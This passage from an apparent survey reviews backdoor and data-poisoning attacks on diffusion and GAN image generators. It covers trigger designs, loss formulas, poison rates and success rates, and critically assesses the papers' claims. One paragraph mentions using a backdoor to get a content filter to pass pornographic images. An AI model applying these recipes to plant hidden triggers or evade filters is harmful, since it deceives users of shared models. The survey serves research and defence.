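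As with BadDiffusion's smallest box, a weaker trigger made the attack less reliable. When the trigger made up only 10% of its mixture with noise, the success rate for horses fell to 83.4% with the original sampler and 79.1% with DDIM. When it made up 70%, traces of it remained in the output. With 20,000 training steps, the attack never succeeded, but with 50,000 its success rate reached 85.9%.

Chen and colleagues report no poison rate, and their set-up has no direct equivalent to one. For the horse target, the model trained on every horse twice, once on the ordinary path and once on the triggered one. For the handwritten 8s, they added a batch of targets half as large to each batch of training images, so a third of the examples were on the triggered path. That share is far above the 10% that BadDiffusion needs.

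A more serious limitation is that TrojDiff needs its own sampler. Its network learns to predict plain ε on both paths, so the sampler has to remove the trigger, using formulas that contain the trigger and γ. Chen and colleagues assume that the victim runs an ordinary sampler, while the attacker activates the backdoor with the modified one. To change what the victim's computer produces, the attacker would have to replace both the noise and the sampling code there, and anyone able to do that could insert a chosen image without a backdoor. The high success rates therefore show that one set of weights can hold two generative processes, but they give little evidence of how an attacker would use the second one against a victim.

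### Why BadDiffusion fails on faster samplers

BadDiffusion does not modify the sampler, but its success depends on which one the victim uses. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and 10% poisoning, the MSE was 0.009 with the original sampler. It rose to 0.128 with DDIM and 0.130 with DPM-Solver, both faster samplers, close to the 0.148 of a clean model. Since users often prefer faster samplers, this greatly reduces the threat.

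*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) traces the failure to a factor of two. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step also has to remove that noise, so it subtracts more of the network's prediction than a deterministic sampler does, and exactly twice as much in the limit of very small steps. BadDiffusion trains the network to include about ½√(1 − ā_t) of the trigger in its prediction, which is the right amount for a sampler that adds noise. A deterministic sampler then subtracts only half of what is necessary, so the network has to include √(1 − ā_t) of the trigger instead.

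VillanDiffusion makes this correction through a setting in the loss, which is 0 for deterministic samplers and 1 for random ones. An attacker must therefore guess in advance which kind the victim will use. Chou and colleagues also checked the explanation by varying the randomness of DDIM under BadDiffusion. They write that BadDiffusion worked without randomness and failed with it, the opposite of what their theory predicts. This is probably a slip, because BadDiffusion's failure with DPM-Solver, a deterministic sampler, agrees with the theory.

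The attack also covers more kinds of model. VillanDiffusion writes the triggered path as

x_t = a(t) · x_0 + c(t) · r + b(t) · ε,

where a(t) and b(t) are whatever schedules the victim's model already uses for the image and the noise, and c(t) is the attacker's schedule for the trigger. In the models of Ho and colleagues, the image fades as the noise grows. Score-based models, an older type, keep the image at full strength and add so much noise that it drowns. Latent diffusion models apply the noise to a compressed version of the image. One derivation gives the loss for any of these, and BadDiffusion is a special case of it.

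On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same public model as before for 100 epochs and tested seven fast samplers in nine configurations. A poison rate of about 10% was enough for the attack to work in all of them. With the hat as target, FIDs were lower than the clean model's at poison rates under 70% and only about 10% higher at 90%.

The attack worked less well on larger faces. At 20% poisoning, it succeeded on the CelebA-HQ model but raised the FID by 25% to 85%, enough for a user who checked the advertised score to reject the model. BadDiffusion, with a different training set-up, had lowered the FID at the same poison rate. Chou and colleagues conjecture that longer training would reduce the damage.

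They also report successful attacks on a latent diffusion model of faces and on a score-based model that they trained themselves, and describe both attacks as the first of their kind. They ran most CIFAR-10 experiments three times, but had the resources for only one run for each of these models and for CelebA-HQ.

Despite this range, VillanDiffusion's noise-trigger attack produces less varied outputs than TrojDiff. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) notes that it produces only a fixed image, while TrojDiff can also produce images from a whole class. VillanDiffusion can also use words in a prompt as triggers, but that attack works through the model's text input.

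### Fainter triggers and lower poison rates

The grey boxes, stop signs and Hello Kitty pictures used as triggers in 2022 and 2023 were convenient for experiments, but the method does not require a recognisable picture. Later researchers used an optimisation procedure to choose the trigger.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), a trained generator produces the trigger. The trigger is faint, and unlike in TrojDiff, the noise around it has its normal strength. One model can hold several triggers, each with its own target image. Another version gives each noise sample a different trigger, much as Nguyen and Tran's attack did for each photograph given to a classifier.

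*UIBDiffusion* (2024) takes its trigger from earlier work on universal adversarial perturbations, single faint patterns that each make a trained classifier mislabel almost any image. The researchers found that such a pattern also works as a trigger for diffusion models, and that the same pattern works across different models and samplers. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks at low poison rates, with comparable image quality when the trigger is absent. According to *TooBad*, the attack plants the trigger with VillanDiffusion's method, including its noising path, so only the pattern is new.

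The minimum error is Φ(−‖r‖/2), so a faint trigger r can work if its length as a vector, ‖r‖, is large enough. But if only k noise values may change, each by at most e, that length is at most e√k. For instance, with e = 0.2 and k equal to a quarter of CIFAR-10's 3,072 noise values, the maximum length is about 5.5, which gives a minimum error of about 0.3%.

Truong and Le observe in *TooBad* that some triggers work much better than others under identical training. Chou and colleagues' figures also support this; at 5% poisoning, for example, the stop sign trigger produced half the error of the grey box when the target image was the hat. Truong and Le therefore optimise the trigger on a clean model first, so that the backdoor training has to change less. They also limit how large the pattern is and how many values it affects.

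They report a success rate above 85% on CIFAR-10 with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, which is 250 images if the attacker uses the full training set. They say earlier attacks typically needed 10% on the same data. At 5% poisoning, their attack succeeded almost every time after 3 to 5 epochs, while earlier methods needed 30 to 50 epochs at 10% poisoning for a comparable result.

The 10% baseline agrees with BadDiffusion's results for fine-tuning but not for training from scratch, where a 5% poison rate was enough to reproduce the target almost perfectly. Compared with that 5%, the poison rate has fallen tenfold rather than twentyfold, although BadDiffusion also needed 400 epochs.

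Truong and Le argue that a low poison rate makes the attack practical because attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data. Their threat model weakens this argument. The attacker fine-tunes the model using VillanDiffusion's altered noising path and then publishes the weights, so outsiders never inspect the poisoned images. One attacker they consider is a company that fine-tunes models for customers. It chooses the loss and can poison as many images as it likes, so it would gain more from the shorter training than from the lower poison rate.

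## Experiments on text-to-image models with a trigger in the prompt

Attacks on classifiers relied on an input that comes from outside and on training data that pair each input with a desired output. Text-to-image models again provide both, in the form of prompts and captioned pictures.

A trigger in the prompt also needs simpler training than one in the starting noise. The software gives the prompt to the denoising network at every step, so the trigger doesn't have to survive in the half-finished image, and the attacker needs no second noising path. For the version of VillanDiffusion with triggers in the caption, Chou and colleagues use the loss

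‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖².

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise ε at step t. In the first half, the network receives a noisy training picture x_t and its encoded caption c. In the second half, it receives y_t, a noisy copy of the target picture, and c′, the same caption with the trigger added. Each half is the ordinary training loss for a captioned picture. Neither half depends on the sampler, so the attacker no longer has to guess which kind the victim will use.

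The attacks of 2022 and 2023 differ mainly in which part of the model they alter. A tokenizer splits the prompt into words and word fragments, called tokens, and looks them up in a dictionary. The text encoder then processes the tokens, and its output guides the denoising network.

### The text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model, by changing only its text encoder. Their best-known trigger is the Cyrillic letter о, which looks the same as a Latin o. In one version of the attack, the trigger overrides the whole prompt, so a request for boats on a lake produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley. In the other, the trigger adds an attribute to the requested picture, such as a black-and-white style.

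The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder. One copy, the teacher E, never changes. The other, the student E*, trains on the loss

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor,

L_utility = average of d(E(w), E*(w)),

L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), E*(v ⊕ t)).

In these formulas, w is an ordinary caption, v ⊕ t is a caption with the trigger in it, and y is the attacker's target text. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which falls as two vectors get closer in direction. The first term keeps the student's vectors for ordinary captions close to the teacher's. The second term moves the student's vector for any triggered caption towards the teacher's vector for the target text, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". For the attribute version, y is the original caption with the attribute replacing the word that contains the trigger. Struppek and colleagues set β to 0.1. Rawat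 and colleagues' ReD uses a clean generator as a teacher in much the same way.

The training needs English captions but no pictures. Training a single backdoor took about 100 seconds on one GPU and used 6,400 triggered captions, 64 in each of 100 steps. The backdoor did not improve with more than 3,200 captions.

Struppek and colleagues doubt that a success rate suits this kind of attack. They measured how close the vectors of triggered prompts came to the target's vector, and used a clean copy of CLIP, a model that scores how well images match texts, to compare the resulting pictures with the target text. They report that triggers still reliably produced their targets when one encoder held 32 backdoors, but without a count of failures, this result can't be compared with the percentages from other attacks. In certain prompts, a single Cyrillic letter left traces of the original request in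 the picture, and several letters had to be changed to remove them. The attribute version also sometimes failed on celebrities with a distinctive appearance.

On ordinary prompts, the clean model had an FID of 17.05, and the number of triggered captions had no noticeable effect on the score. Struppek and colleagues also tested whether the altered encoder still matched texts to images by using it with CLIP's image encoder to classify photographs. Accuracy was 69.8% with the clean encoder and fell only slightly even with many backdoors.

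An attack on the encoder leaves the denoising network clean, so the attacker can only obtain pictures that some ordinary prompt would already produce. If a model's makers had filtered out all violent pictures, for example, the attacker could not obtain one. An altered encoder also works outside image generation. Struppek and colleagues put theirs into an image search engine, and changing one character in the query brought up pictures close to the target.

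### The denoising network

BadT2I, the attack in Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, leaves the text encoder alone and fine-tunes the denoising network of the same Stable Diffusion 1.4. The trigger is a zero-width space, a character that software processes but screens do not show. There are three kinds of target, each with its own training method:

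- **Pixels.** The attacker pastes a patch of 128 × 128 pixels into the top left corner of training pictures and adds the trigger to their captions.
- **Objects.** To turn dogs into cats, the attacker takes 250 captioned pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in the captions and adds the trigger. The network has to make the prediction that a frozen clean copy makes for the original caption. Another 250 pictures, of dogs, keep ordinary requests for dogs working.
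- **Styles.** For a triggered caption, the network has to make the prediction that the clean copy makes when the caption ends with a phrase such as "oil painting".

In all three attacks, a second term carries half the weight of the loss and keeps predictions for ordinary captions close to those of the clean copy. Each training step used 16 examples. The pixel attack took less than two hours on four A100 GPUs.

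| Target | Training steps | Success (%) | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | 12.97 |
| Patch with a landscape | 2,000 | 97.8 | 13.00 |
| Patch with a smiling face | 2,000 | 88.5 | 13.30 |
| Patch with the letter M | 2,000 | 98.8 | 13.44 |
| Dog becomes cat | 8,000 | 65.8 | 12.75 |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0 | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photo | 8,000 | 75.7 | 13.16 |
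| Watercolour painting | 8,000 | 60.1 | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 8,000 | 64.9 | 13.16 |

Zhai and colleagues trained separate classifiers to decide whether a picture showed the target. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate for objects and more than 95% accurate for patches and styles, so their errors can't explain why backdoors targeting objects and styles succeeded so much less often than those targeting most patches. A patch has the same pixels every time, whereas a cat has to fit a new scene in each picture. Zhai and colleagues found that diffusion models learn pixel details faster than meaning.

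The object backdoor generalized to a word with a related meaning. A triggered prompt for a puppy produced a kitten, although the training captions contained only "dog" and "dogs".

The FIDs changed by less than half a point in either direction, which a user would not notice. But FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. Zhai and colleagues also measured how well the images matched the text, but they did this for triggered prompts, where the score rose towards that of a clean model given the target text.

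Despite the title of their paper, Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training, which the frozen copy requires. They also tried the patch attack as plain data poisoning, without the second loss term. The backdoor grew stronger as the poison rate rose, but at every setting they compared, both the patch and the ordinary pictures were worse than with the full method. An attacker who can only add captioned pictures to a dataset therefore seems able to plant this backdoor, though with worse results.

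The backdoor also survived 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, after which the patch still appeared with an MSE of 0.068. The patch disappeared quickly when the fine-tuning data included ordinary pictures with the trigger at the start of their captions, but a user would have to know the trigger to add such pictures.

Chou and colleagues also left the text encoder unchanged in their caption attack. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50,000 steps, one example at a time, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the network's own weights. They put the trigger at the end of the caption and used one fixed image as the target. The loss gave equal weight to the target and the ordinary images.

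The experiments tested ten triggers on two captioned datasets, one of faces and one of 833 Pokémon pictures. FID was slightly lower with a backdoor than without one on the faces, but not on the Pokémon pictures. The measures of success were the MSE between output and target, and the share of outputs whose MSE was below a chosen threshold.

The results depended on how much the trigger changed the caption's vector. The made-up word "mignneko" changed it a lot and worked well in both datasets. "Anonymous" worked on the faces but did badly on the Pokémon, where it left the vector almost the same. Because the text encoder was frozen, the denoising network received nearly identical inputs for triggered and ordinary Pokémon captions, and tended to produce the target about equally often for both. A faint trigger in the noise causes the same problem.

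### A few pictures and a personalisation tool

Both of these attacks need a sizeable training run. Personalisation tools let an attacker plant a backdoor with less training. They teach an already trained model a new object, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of pictures and a phrase like "[V] dog", where "[V]" is an unusual string. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) paired the phrase with the wrong pictures, for example "[V] car" with four to six photographs of one particular dog.

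The experiments used two popular tools on the same version of Stable Diffusion. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the tokenizer's dictionary and learns a vector for it, leaving the denoising network unchanged. Each run took 2,000 steps and used four pictures. DreamBooth uses existing dictionary entries and fine-tunes the denoising network. Each of its runs took 300 steps and used two pictures.

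With Textual Inversion, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time for five target objects and two triggers. With DreamBooth, the rate varied from 44% to 100%. DreamBooth also badly damaged the model. Averaged over ten backdoored models, only 6% of the pictures for "a photo of fridge" showed a fridge according to CLIP, and the best category, dogs, reached only 43%. The clean model scored at least 94% in all seven categories tested, and the Textual Inversion models averaged at least 99%. FIDs measured against pictures from the clean model showed the same pattern. The Textual Inversion models scored about the same as the clean model with a new random seed, while DreamBooth's averages were between 67 and 95.

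Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% success rate with 69.4% for BadT2I, the average of its two object results. The comparison is unfair to BadT2I because Zhai and colleagues tested it on varied captions, and a dog and a cat in the same scene can look quite similar. Huang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from one simple prompt, "a photo of a [V] car", and used CLIP only to check whether each was closer to a car or to the class of the target, such as a dog. They argue that the attack is especially dangerous because it can produce a specific individual, such as a particular politician, but when the target is a specific dog, a picture of any dog would pass this test.

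They also mention that a single picture might be enough, but their experiments don't establish this. In one test they used six pictures each time and varied how many showed the dog. The rest showed ordinary cars, and the trigger was "[V] car". Textual Inversion succeeded 1% of the time with one or two dog pictures, 75% with three and 98% with five. Training on one dog picture alone could give a different result.

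### Brands and everyday words

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, imagined a company that pays to have its logo appear in generated pictures. The trigger word "burger" targets McDonald's, "coffee" targets Starbucks and "drink" targets Coca-Cola. The picture should still show what the user asked for, but with the brand on it.

Vice and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF at three points. The simplest attack adds or replaces tokens after the tokenizer has processed the prompt. It takes a few lines of ordinary code and changes no network, and they concede that an expert would easily find it. The other two attacks fine-tune either the text encoder or the denoising network on 250 pictures of each brand, in batches of four, for a number of rounds that varied between experiments.

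Vice and colleagues report that the backdoors made the brands more than five times as likely to appear as usual, without harming ordinary pictures. They judged the pictures with CLIP and with BLIP, a captioning model. Clean models sometimes draw logos too, so the absolute increase depends on how often they do. For example, a fivefold increase would raise the share of coffee cups with a Starbucks logo from 2% to 10%, or from 15% to 75%.

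### What a user could notice

The triggers in these attacks range from strange words to words that everyone uses. Hardly anyone would type "mignneko" or "[V] car" by chance, and a user who did would notice that it was unusual. But many people copy prompts, and popular prompts already contain odd strings of keywords. Struppek and colleagues took some prompts from a prompt-sharing website, and these include keywords such as "octane render" and "trending on artstation", so a user could easily miss one more odd word.

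Readers can't spot a look-alike letter or a zero-width space, but software can find both with a simple check for unexpected characters. Most users would activate such a backdoor only by pasting a prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread altered prompts online, or offer a tool that claims to improve prompts and swaps a letter while doing so. The victim would then have to use both the attacker's model and the altered prompt, and the experiments test only what happens once both are in place.

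Users can still trigger a backdoor by accident. Anyone who writes in Russian types the Cyrillic о constantly. Struppek and colleagues also list accented letters such as ô as possible triggers, and these appear in ordinary prompts, such as a request for a view of the Côte d'Azur. Web pages sometimes contain zero-width spaces to mark where a long word may break, so people can copy them into a prompt unknowingly.

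A trigger made of common words can also activate the backdoor by accident. Zhai and colleagues tried the phrase "I love diffusion" and found that the patch also appeared for prompts containing only part of it. They fixed this by adding counterexamples to the training data, with captions that contained only part of the phrase or all of it but not at the start. After that, only the complete phrase at the beginning of a prompt activated the backdoor.

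Huang and colleagues used the phrase "beautiful car" as a trigger that made the model produce a dog. In their sample pictures, Textual Inversion left "beautiful" and "car" unaffected when they appeared separately, while DreamBooth disturbed both. No reader would find "a photo of a beautiful car on a road" suspicious, so this trigger is harder to notice in a prompt than a rare string. But a user who asks for a beautiful car and gets a dog knows at once that something is wrong. The extra dictionary entry could also reveal the attack. Huang and colleagues think it would be hard to find among tens of thousands, but someone with the original model's dictionary could compare the two.

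With "burger" as the trigger, the attacker wants unsuspecting users to activate the backdoor, so there is no need to plant a prompt. But the target image has to be inconspicuous. People who ask for a burger and get a McDonald's burger may notice nothing odd, whereas an offensive picture would soon reveal the backdoor. In general, the more common the trigger, the closer the target has to be to what users expect.

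The person who types the trigger can also be the attacker. Zhai and colleagues describe a backdoor that lets someone get past a filter and generate pornographic images from a harmless-looking prompt. The trigger can then look strange to other users, as long as it passes the filter.

### Edited weights and triggers based on meaning

Later attacks need even less training or don't require fixed trigger wording. EvilEdit (2024) directly edits a small set of the model's weights instead of training on poisoned examples, so poison rate doesn't apply to it. Particular words in the prompt still trigger the backdoor.

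Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also edit the model's weights, but their trigger is the prompt's meaning. The backdoor activates when a prompt describes a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene, however the user words it. They report a 100% success rate on the datasets they tested and much lower detection rates than for earlier attacks.

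This trigger adds no strange word or hidden character to the prompt. A tool that rewords prompts would remove a Cyrillic letter but probably not a described scene. However, the attacker has less control over who activates the backdoor, because anyone who asks for the same scene will activate it. Chen and colleagues train the model to behave normally when a prompt contains only part of the combination, which reduces accidental activations from incomplete descriptions but not from users who describe the whole scene by coincidence.

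## Experiments that need no trigger at generation

Most attacks on generators need a particular input, such as a value in the noise, a hidden character or a described scene. Some don't, and researchers call several of these triggerless or invisible, though they work differently. In Salem and colleagues' dropout attack on classifiers, random events inside the network activate the backdoor. An attacker can also try to hide a mark in every image a generator produces, or make it return wrong or marked pictures for some ordinary requests. A hidden mark or wrong picture counts as a backdoor only if something activates it.

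### A hidden string in every training image

Yang and colleagues tried to attack a GAN through its training data alone. They took 20 categories of photographs from LSUN, a public collection of scenes and objects with roughly 600,000 to 1.5 million pictures in each category. They hid a short string in every picture with a ready-made encoder of the kind Li and colleagues used against classifiers. Then they trained StyleGAN3, with its usual loss and architecture, on the altered pictures and compared it with one trained on the originals.

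The experiments used three measures of quality. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares image features much as FID does, but without assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. Lower is better. EQ_T measures how exactly the output moves when the network's internal picture moves, a central feature of StyleGAN3's design. Higher is better. The third measure was the accuracy of four image classifiers trained on pictures from each generator.

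| Measure | Clean StyleGAN3 | Poisoned StyleGAN3 |
|---|---|---|
| KID | 0.0093 | 0.0059 |
| FID | 18.91 | 18.70 |
| EQ_T | 54.35 | 52.78 |
| ResNet18 accuracy (%) | 97.22 | 97.37 |
| ResNet34 accuracy (%) | 98.25 | 98.47 |
| ResNet50 accuracy (%) | 99.38 | 99.49 |
| VGG16 accuracy (%) | 98.89 | 98.36 |

Yang and colleagues write that the poisoned model has the higher KID and FID, which would mean worse images, but in their table both scores are lower. They conclude that its images are of comparable quality, and the figures do support the conclusion that quality did not suffer. However, they don't say whether they compared the poisoned model's images with the original photographs or the altered ones. A model trained on altered photographs could score well against those even if the alteration had done some harm.

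They also write that classifier accuracy drops sharply on the poisoned model's images, to below 1%, and take this as evidence that the trigger is well hidden. But in the table, three of the four classifiers did slightly better on those images, and VGG16 did only 0.53 points worse. Perhaps they meant that the differences were below 1 point, which is true.

Neither reading supports the claim of stealth. If accuracy had collapsed, anyone who trained a classifier on the images would have noticed. If accuracy was unchanged, the hidden mark may have been harmless, or StyleGAN3 may never have learned to reproduce it. Yang and colleagues could have checked by running their decoder on generated images and counting how often it recovered the string, but they report no such test.

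The experiment therefore doesn't show a backdoor that switches on and off, because StyleGAN3 received no trigger and, with every training picture marked, had no separate ordinary behaviour. There is also no attack success rate. If the string survived, it would be a permanent watermark. That could help an attacker if somebody trained a classifier on the images and the mark distinguished one class from the others. Yang and colleagues marked all 20 categories but don't say whether the string varied between them.

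Having to poison every picture also rules out attackers who can contribute only a few, though someone who hosts an altered copy of a dataset could still carry out the attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave attacks with a smaller share of poisoned pictures to future work.

### False captions and ordinary prompts

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, poisoned only part of a diffusion model's training data, without changing how the model was trained. Following the BadNets recipe, they stamped a trigger on pictures from nine of the ten ImageNet classes in ImageNette and changed their captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the pictures of real garbage trucks clean. They trained Stable Diffusion on this data and on Caltech15, a set of 15 object classes, with binoculars as the target. They also trained a smaller diffusion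 model on CIFAR-10, with deer as the target.

With 10% of the ImageNette pictures poisoned, the model generated 1,000 images for the garbage truck caption, and a separate classifier sorted them. Of these images, 54% showed the wrong object with the trigger on it, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the trigger, 26.1% showed a normal garbage truck, and 0.5% showed a wrong object without the trigger.

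Pan and colleagues call the result trigger amplification, because 73.4% of these outputs carried the trigger when only 10% of the training set did. Comparing against 10% exaggerates the effect, because that is the share among all training pictures, including those with other captions. Their chart uses a better baseline, the share of pictures with the target caption that carry the trigger. ImageNette's ten classes are similar in size, so there were about as many poisoned pictures as real pictures of garbage trucks. The baseline is therefore about 50%, and the trigger was roughly one and a half times as common in the outputs.

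A model that learned this mixture perfectly would draw the wrong object about half the time, which is close to the observed 54.5%. But such a model would never draw a garbage truck with the trigger, because no training picture showed one. The actual model put the trigger on about 43% of its garbage trucks, so it had evidently learned to associate the trigger with the caption, independently of the object in the picture.

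At a poison rate of 1%, most of the triggered outputs showed the correct object, but from 5% upwards wrong objects became much more common. Setting the model to follow the caption more closely also made the trigger appear more often, especially at high poison rates. When Pan and colleagues put the trigger on pictures that appeared more than once in the training data, the model copied its training pictures more closely and produced more wrong objects.

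Image quality barely changed for captions other than the target. The FID on ImageNette was 22.91 without poisoning and 22.88 or 22.94 with it, depending on the trigger. But at a 10% poison rate, a user who asked for garbage trucks would quickly notice the problem, because about half of the pictures would show something else.

This attack needs much less access than BadDiffusion or TrojDiff, since the attacker only has to supply captioned pictures. The stamped pattern can appear in images generated from ordinary captions, but it doesn't activate anything during generation, so the attacker cannot choose which request for a garbage truck goes wrong.

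Pan and colleagues then trained classifiers on the generated pictures, which they present as a defence. With 1% poisoning on ImageNette, a classifier trained directly on the poisoned data gave the attacker's label to 87.1% of triggered pictures. A classifier trained on the diffusion model's pictures did so for only 0.7%, though its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. At 5% poisoning, the rates were 99.4% and 55.6%. The protection was weaker with the second trigger on Caltech15, where training on generated pictures reduced the attack's success rate from 83.0% to 47.7% at 1% poisoning.

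The proposed explanation for the protection is that, at low poison rates, the model turns mislabelled pictures into correctly labelled ones. On this view, a picture of a garbage truck with a trigger on it does little harm because its label is right. However, a backdoor had passed from the data through the generator into some of the classifiers, and an attacker can choose triggers that work with correct labels.

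### When the victim is a classifier

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, turned this route into an attack. The attacker trains a diffusion model on data in which the pictures of one class, for example golf balls, carry a trigger pattern. All captions are correct, and the other classes are clean. The victim then downloads the model to generate extra training pictures for a classifier. The model draws golf balls with the pattern on them, so the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a golf ball. The attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of something else to make the classifier call it a golf ball.

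This attack needs a trigger for the classifier but not for the generator. Lu and colleagues measure the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures as well as its response to triggered ones, so they demonstrate a backdoor that switches on and off, which Yang and colleagues do not.

They trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and gave the classifier equal numbers of clean real pictures and generated ones. They compared this with direct poisoning, where an attacker puts the same trigger into the classifier's real training data. The triggers came from earlier clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct:

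- SIG adds faint wavy stripes to the picture.
- LC first makes the object harder to recognise, so that the classifier has to rely on the trigger.
- Narcissus and COMBAT compute faint, detailed patterns with the help of a substitute classifier.
- U-COMBAT is Lu and colleagues' own version of COMBAT, with one pattern for all pictures.

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. When the attacker marked the whole target class, triggered pictures made up about 5% of the classifier's training data. Lu and colleagues used the same proportion in the direct attack.

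| Trigger | Whole class marked: direct | Whole class marked: through the generator | Half the class marked: direct | Half the class marked: through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| LC | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Narcissus | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 65.2 |

Lu and colleagues describe the attack as comparable in strength to conventional ones. When the attacker marked the whole class, this was true of SIG and LC, but attacks with detailed patterns lost between 18 and 36 points when the generator reproduced the patterns. These losses give reason to doubt that StyleGAN3 preserved Yang and colleagues' string, although it is a different kind of generator. When the attacker marked only half of the class, the generator reproduced the trigger less consistently and every attack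 became weaker.

A victim might well be pleased with the classifier, because its accuracy on clean pictures was 94.2% to 94.4% with the whole class marked, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained without generated pictures. Pictures from a clean diffusion model raised accuracy to 94.5%, so the backdoor lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points, but the victim would have no clean model to compare with. The backdoored diffusion models' FIDs were between 8.99 and 9.47, and the clean model's was 9.03.

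Lu and colleagues needed 393 GPU-hours to train a large diffusion model from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes, whereas fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ten classes took one GPU-hour on a less powerful chip. Ordinary fine-tuning on COMBAT's trigger succeeded only 2.5% of the time and ruined the model's image quality, with an FID of 79.2. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and both the compression and the denoising tend to remove fine detail.

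Lu and colleagues therefore made the trigger more robust and changed the loss to encourage the model to keep the trigger in the target class and out of the others. These steps raised the success rate for COMBAT's pattern to 46.5%, with an FID of 24.8, compared with 23.1 for a model fine-tuned on clean pictures. SIG reached 63.7%. Both attacks used a stronger trigger than the training pictures contained. The strength of COMBAT's pattern rose from 10/255 to 25/255, so the 46.5% doesn't apply to a trigger as faint as the one in training.

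Without the term that protected the other classes, the success rate fell to 0.2%, because the trigger appeared in pictures of every class and the classifier could no longer use it to recognize golf balls. A hidden string that was identical in all of Yang and colleagues' categories would have the same problem.

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tampers with the generation process and leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged. The victim uses Stable Diffusion to produce four variants of each photograph in a small set. For some pictures of the target class, the attacker adds a fixed change to the compressed image partway through denoising, and the remaining steps make the change less visible. The attack needs no unusual input from the user, but the attacker must run the augmentation or be able to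 alter its code.

Xiang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class and tested the attack on six datasets, three of which had only 100 real pictures per class. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of triggered test pictures for CIFAR-10, 97.6% for celebrity faces, 72.4% for ten ImageNet classes, 69.1% for pets, 53.2% for Caltech-101 and 39.9% for 196 car models. The average was 71.7%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged. When the victim trained a different type of classifier from the one the attacker had used to design the trigger, the success rate ranged from 50% to 98%.

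Earlier clean-label attacks did much worse. The best of them, Narcissus, averaged 25.3% on real pictures and 18.4% on generated ones, while COMBAT fell from 22.7% to 7.9%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are less effective on generated images. The other four attacks they tested averaged about 6% or less even on real pictures, so we can't conclude much from small changes in their scores.

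The low scores also depend on the small datasets. In Xiang and colleagues' test, where the attacker had marked about 20 real pictures, COMBAT succeeded on 10.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures before any augmentation. It succeeded on 97.7% in Lu and colleagues' direct test, where the attacker had marked about 2,500. We therefore can't infer from COMBAT's failure in the smaller test how it would perform on a large generated dataset.

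Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks on generated pictures to how confident a clean classifier remains about the true class after the attacker adds the trigger. If the object is still easy to recognise, a classifier in training is less likely to learn the trigger. For the ten ImageNet classes, this confidence with existing triggers was 0.33 on real pictures and 0.45 on generated ones. With their own trigger, it was 0.38 on generated pictures. The explanation fits only part of the data. By this measure, their attack should do worse on generated pictures than existing attacks do on real ones, yet it succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the best existing attack. For pets, the confidence barely changed between real and generated pictures, from 0.29 to 0.30, but COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. The theory behind the measure gives only an upper limit on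 the attacker's error, so the error doesn't have to rise when the limit does.

The evidence that people can't see the trigger is better. Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and showed them groups of five pictures, one of which was poisoned. The participants picked the wrong picture 80.2% of the time, about as often as random guessing would (80%). However, the trigger is a change to a half-denoised image, so the attacker presumably has to pass every picture through Stable Diffusion before showing it to the classifier, which would rule out using a sticker on a real object.

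### Unwanted outputs at a set rate

Aiken and colleagues also target classifiers trained on generated pictures, but their attack, TEMPO-Diffusion, activates on ordinary noise and makes the generator produce marked pictures only some of the time.

As in BadDiffusion, the attacker plants a trigger in the noise while training a diffusion model, in this case one that takes a class label. The trigger is small, 4 × 4 values in the main tests, and appears only during a limited range of noising steps. Every class contains examples with the trigger, but only the victim class has altered targets. Ordinary noise presumably resembles such a small trigger fairly often, which would activate the backdoor by chance. The attack relies on these chance activations, which are a defect in most other attacks. In tests on German traffic signs, a 4 × 4 trigger activated on about 15% of ordinary noise samples and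 an 8 × 8 trigger on about 1%. Triggers confined to the last half of denoising largely failed, while those in the first half or the middle worked.

The models filled in missing parts of pictures, and the mark was an 8 × 8 pixel magenta square. Aiken and colleagues tried three versions of the attack. In the same-class version, the model drew the class the user requested, with the square on it. In the one-to-one version, it drew one specific other class with the square, and in the all-to-one version it could draw any class with the square.

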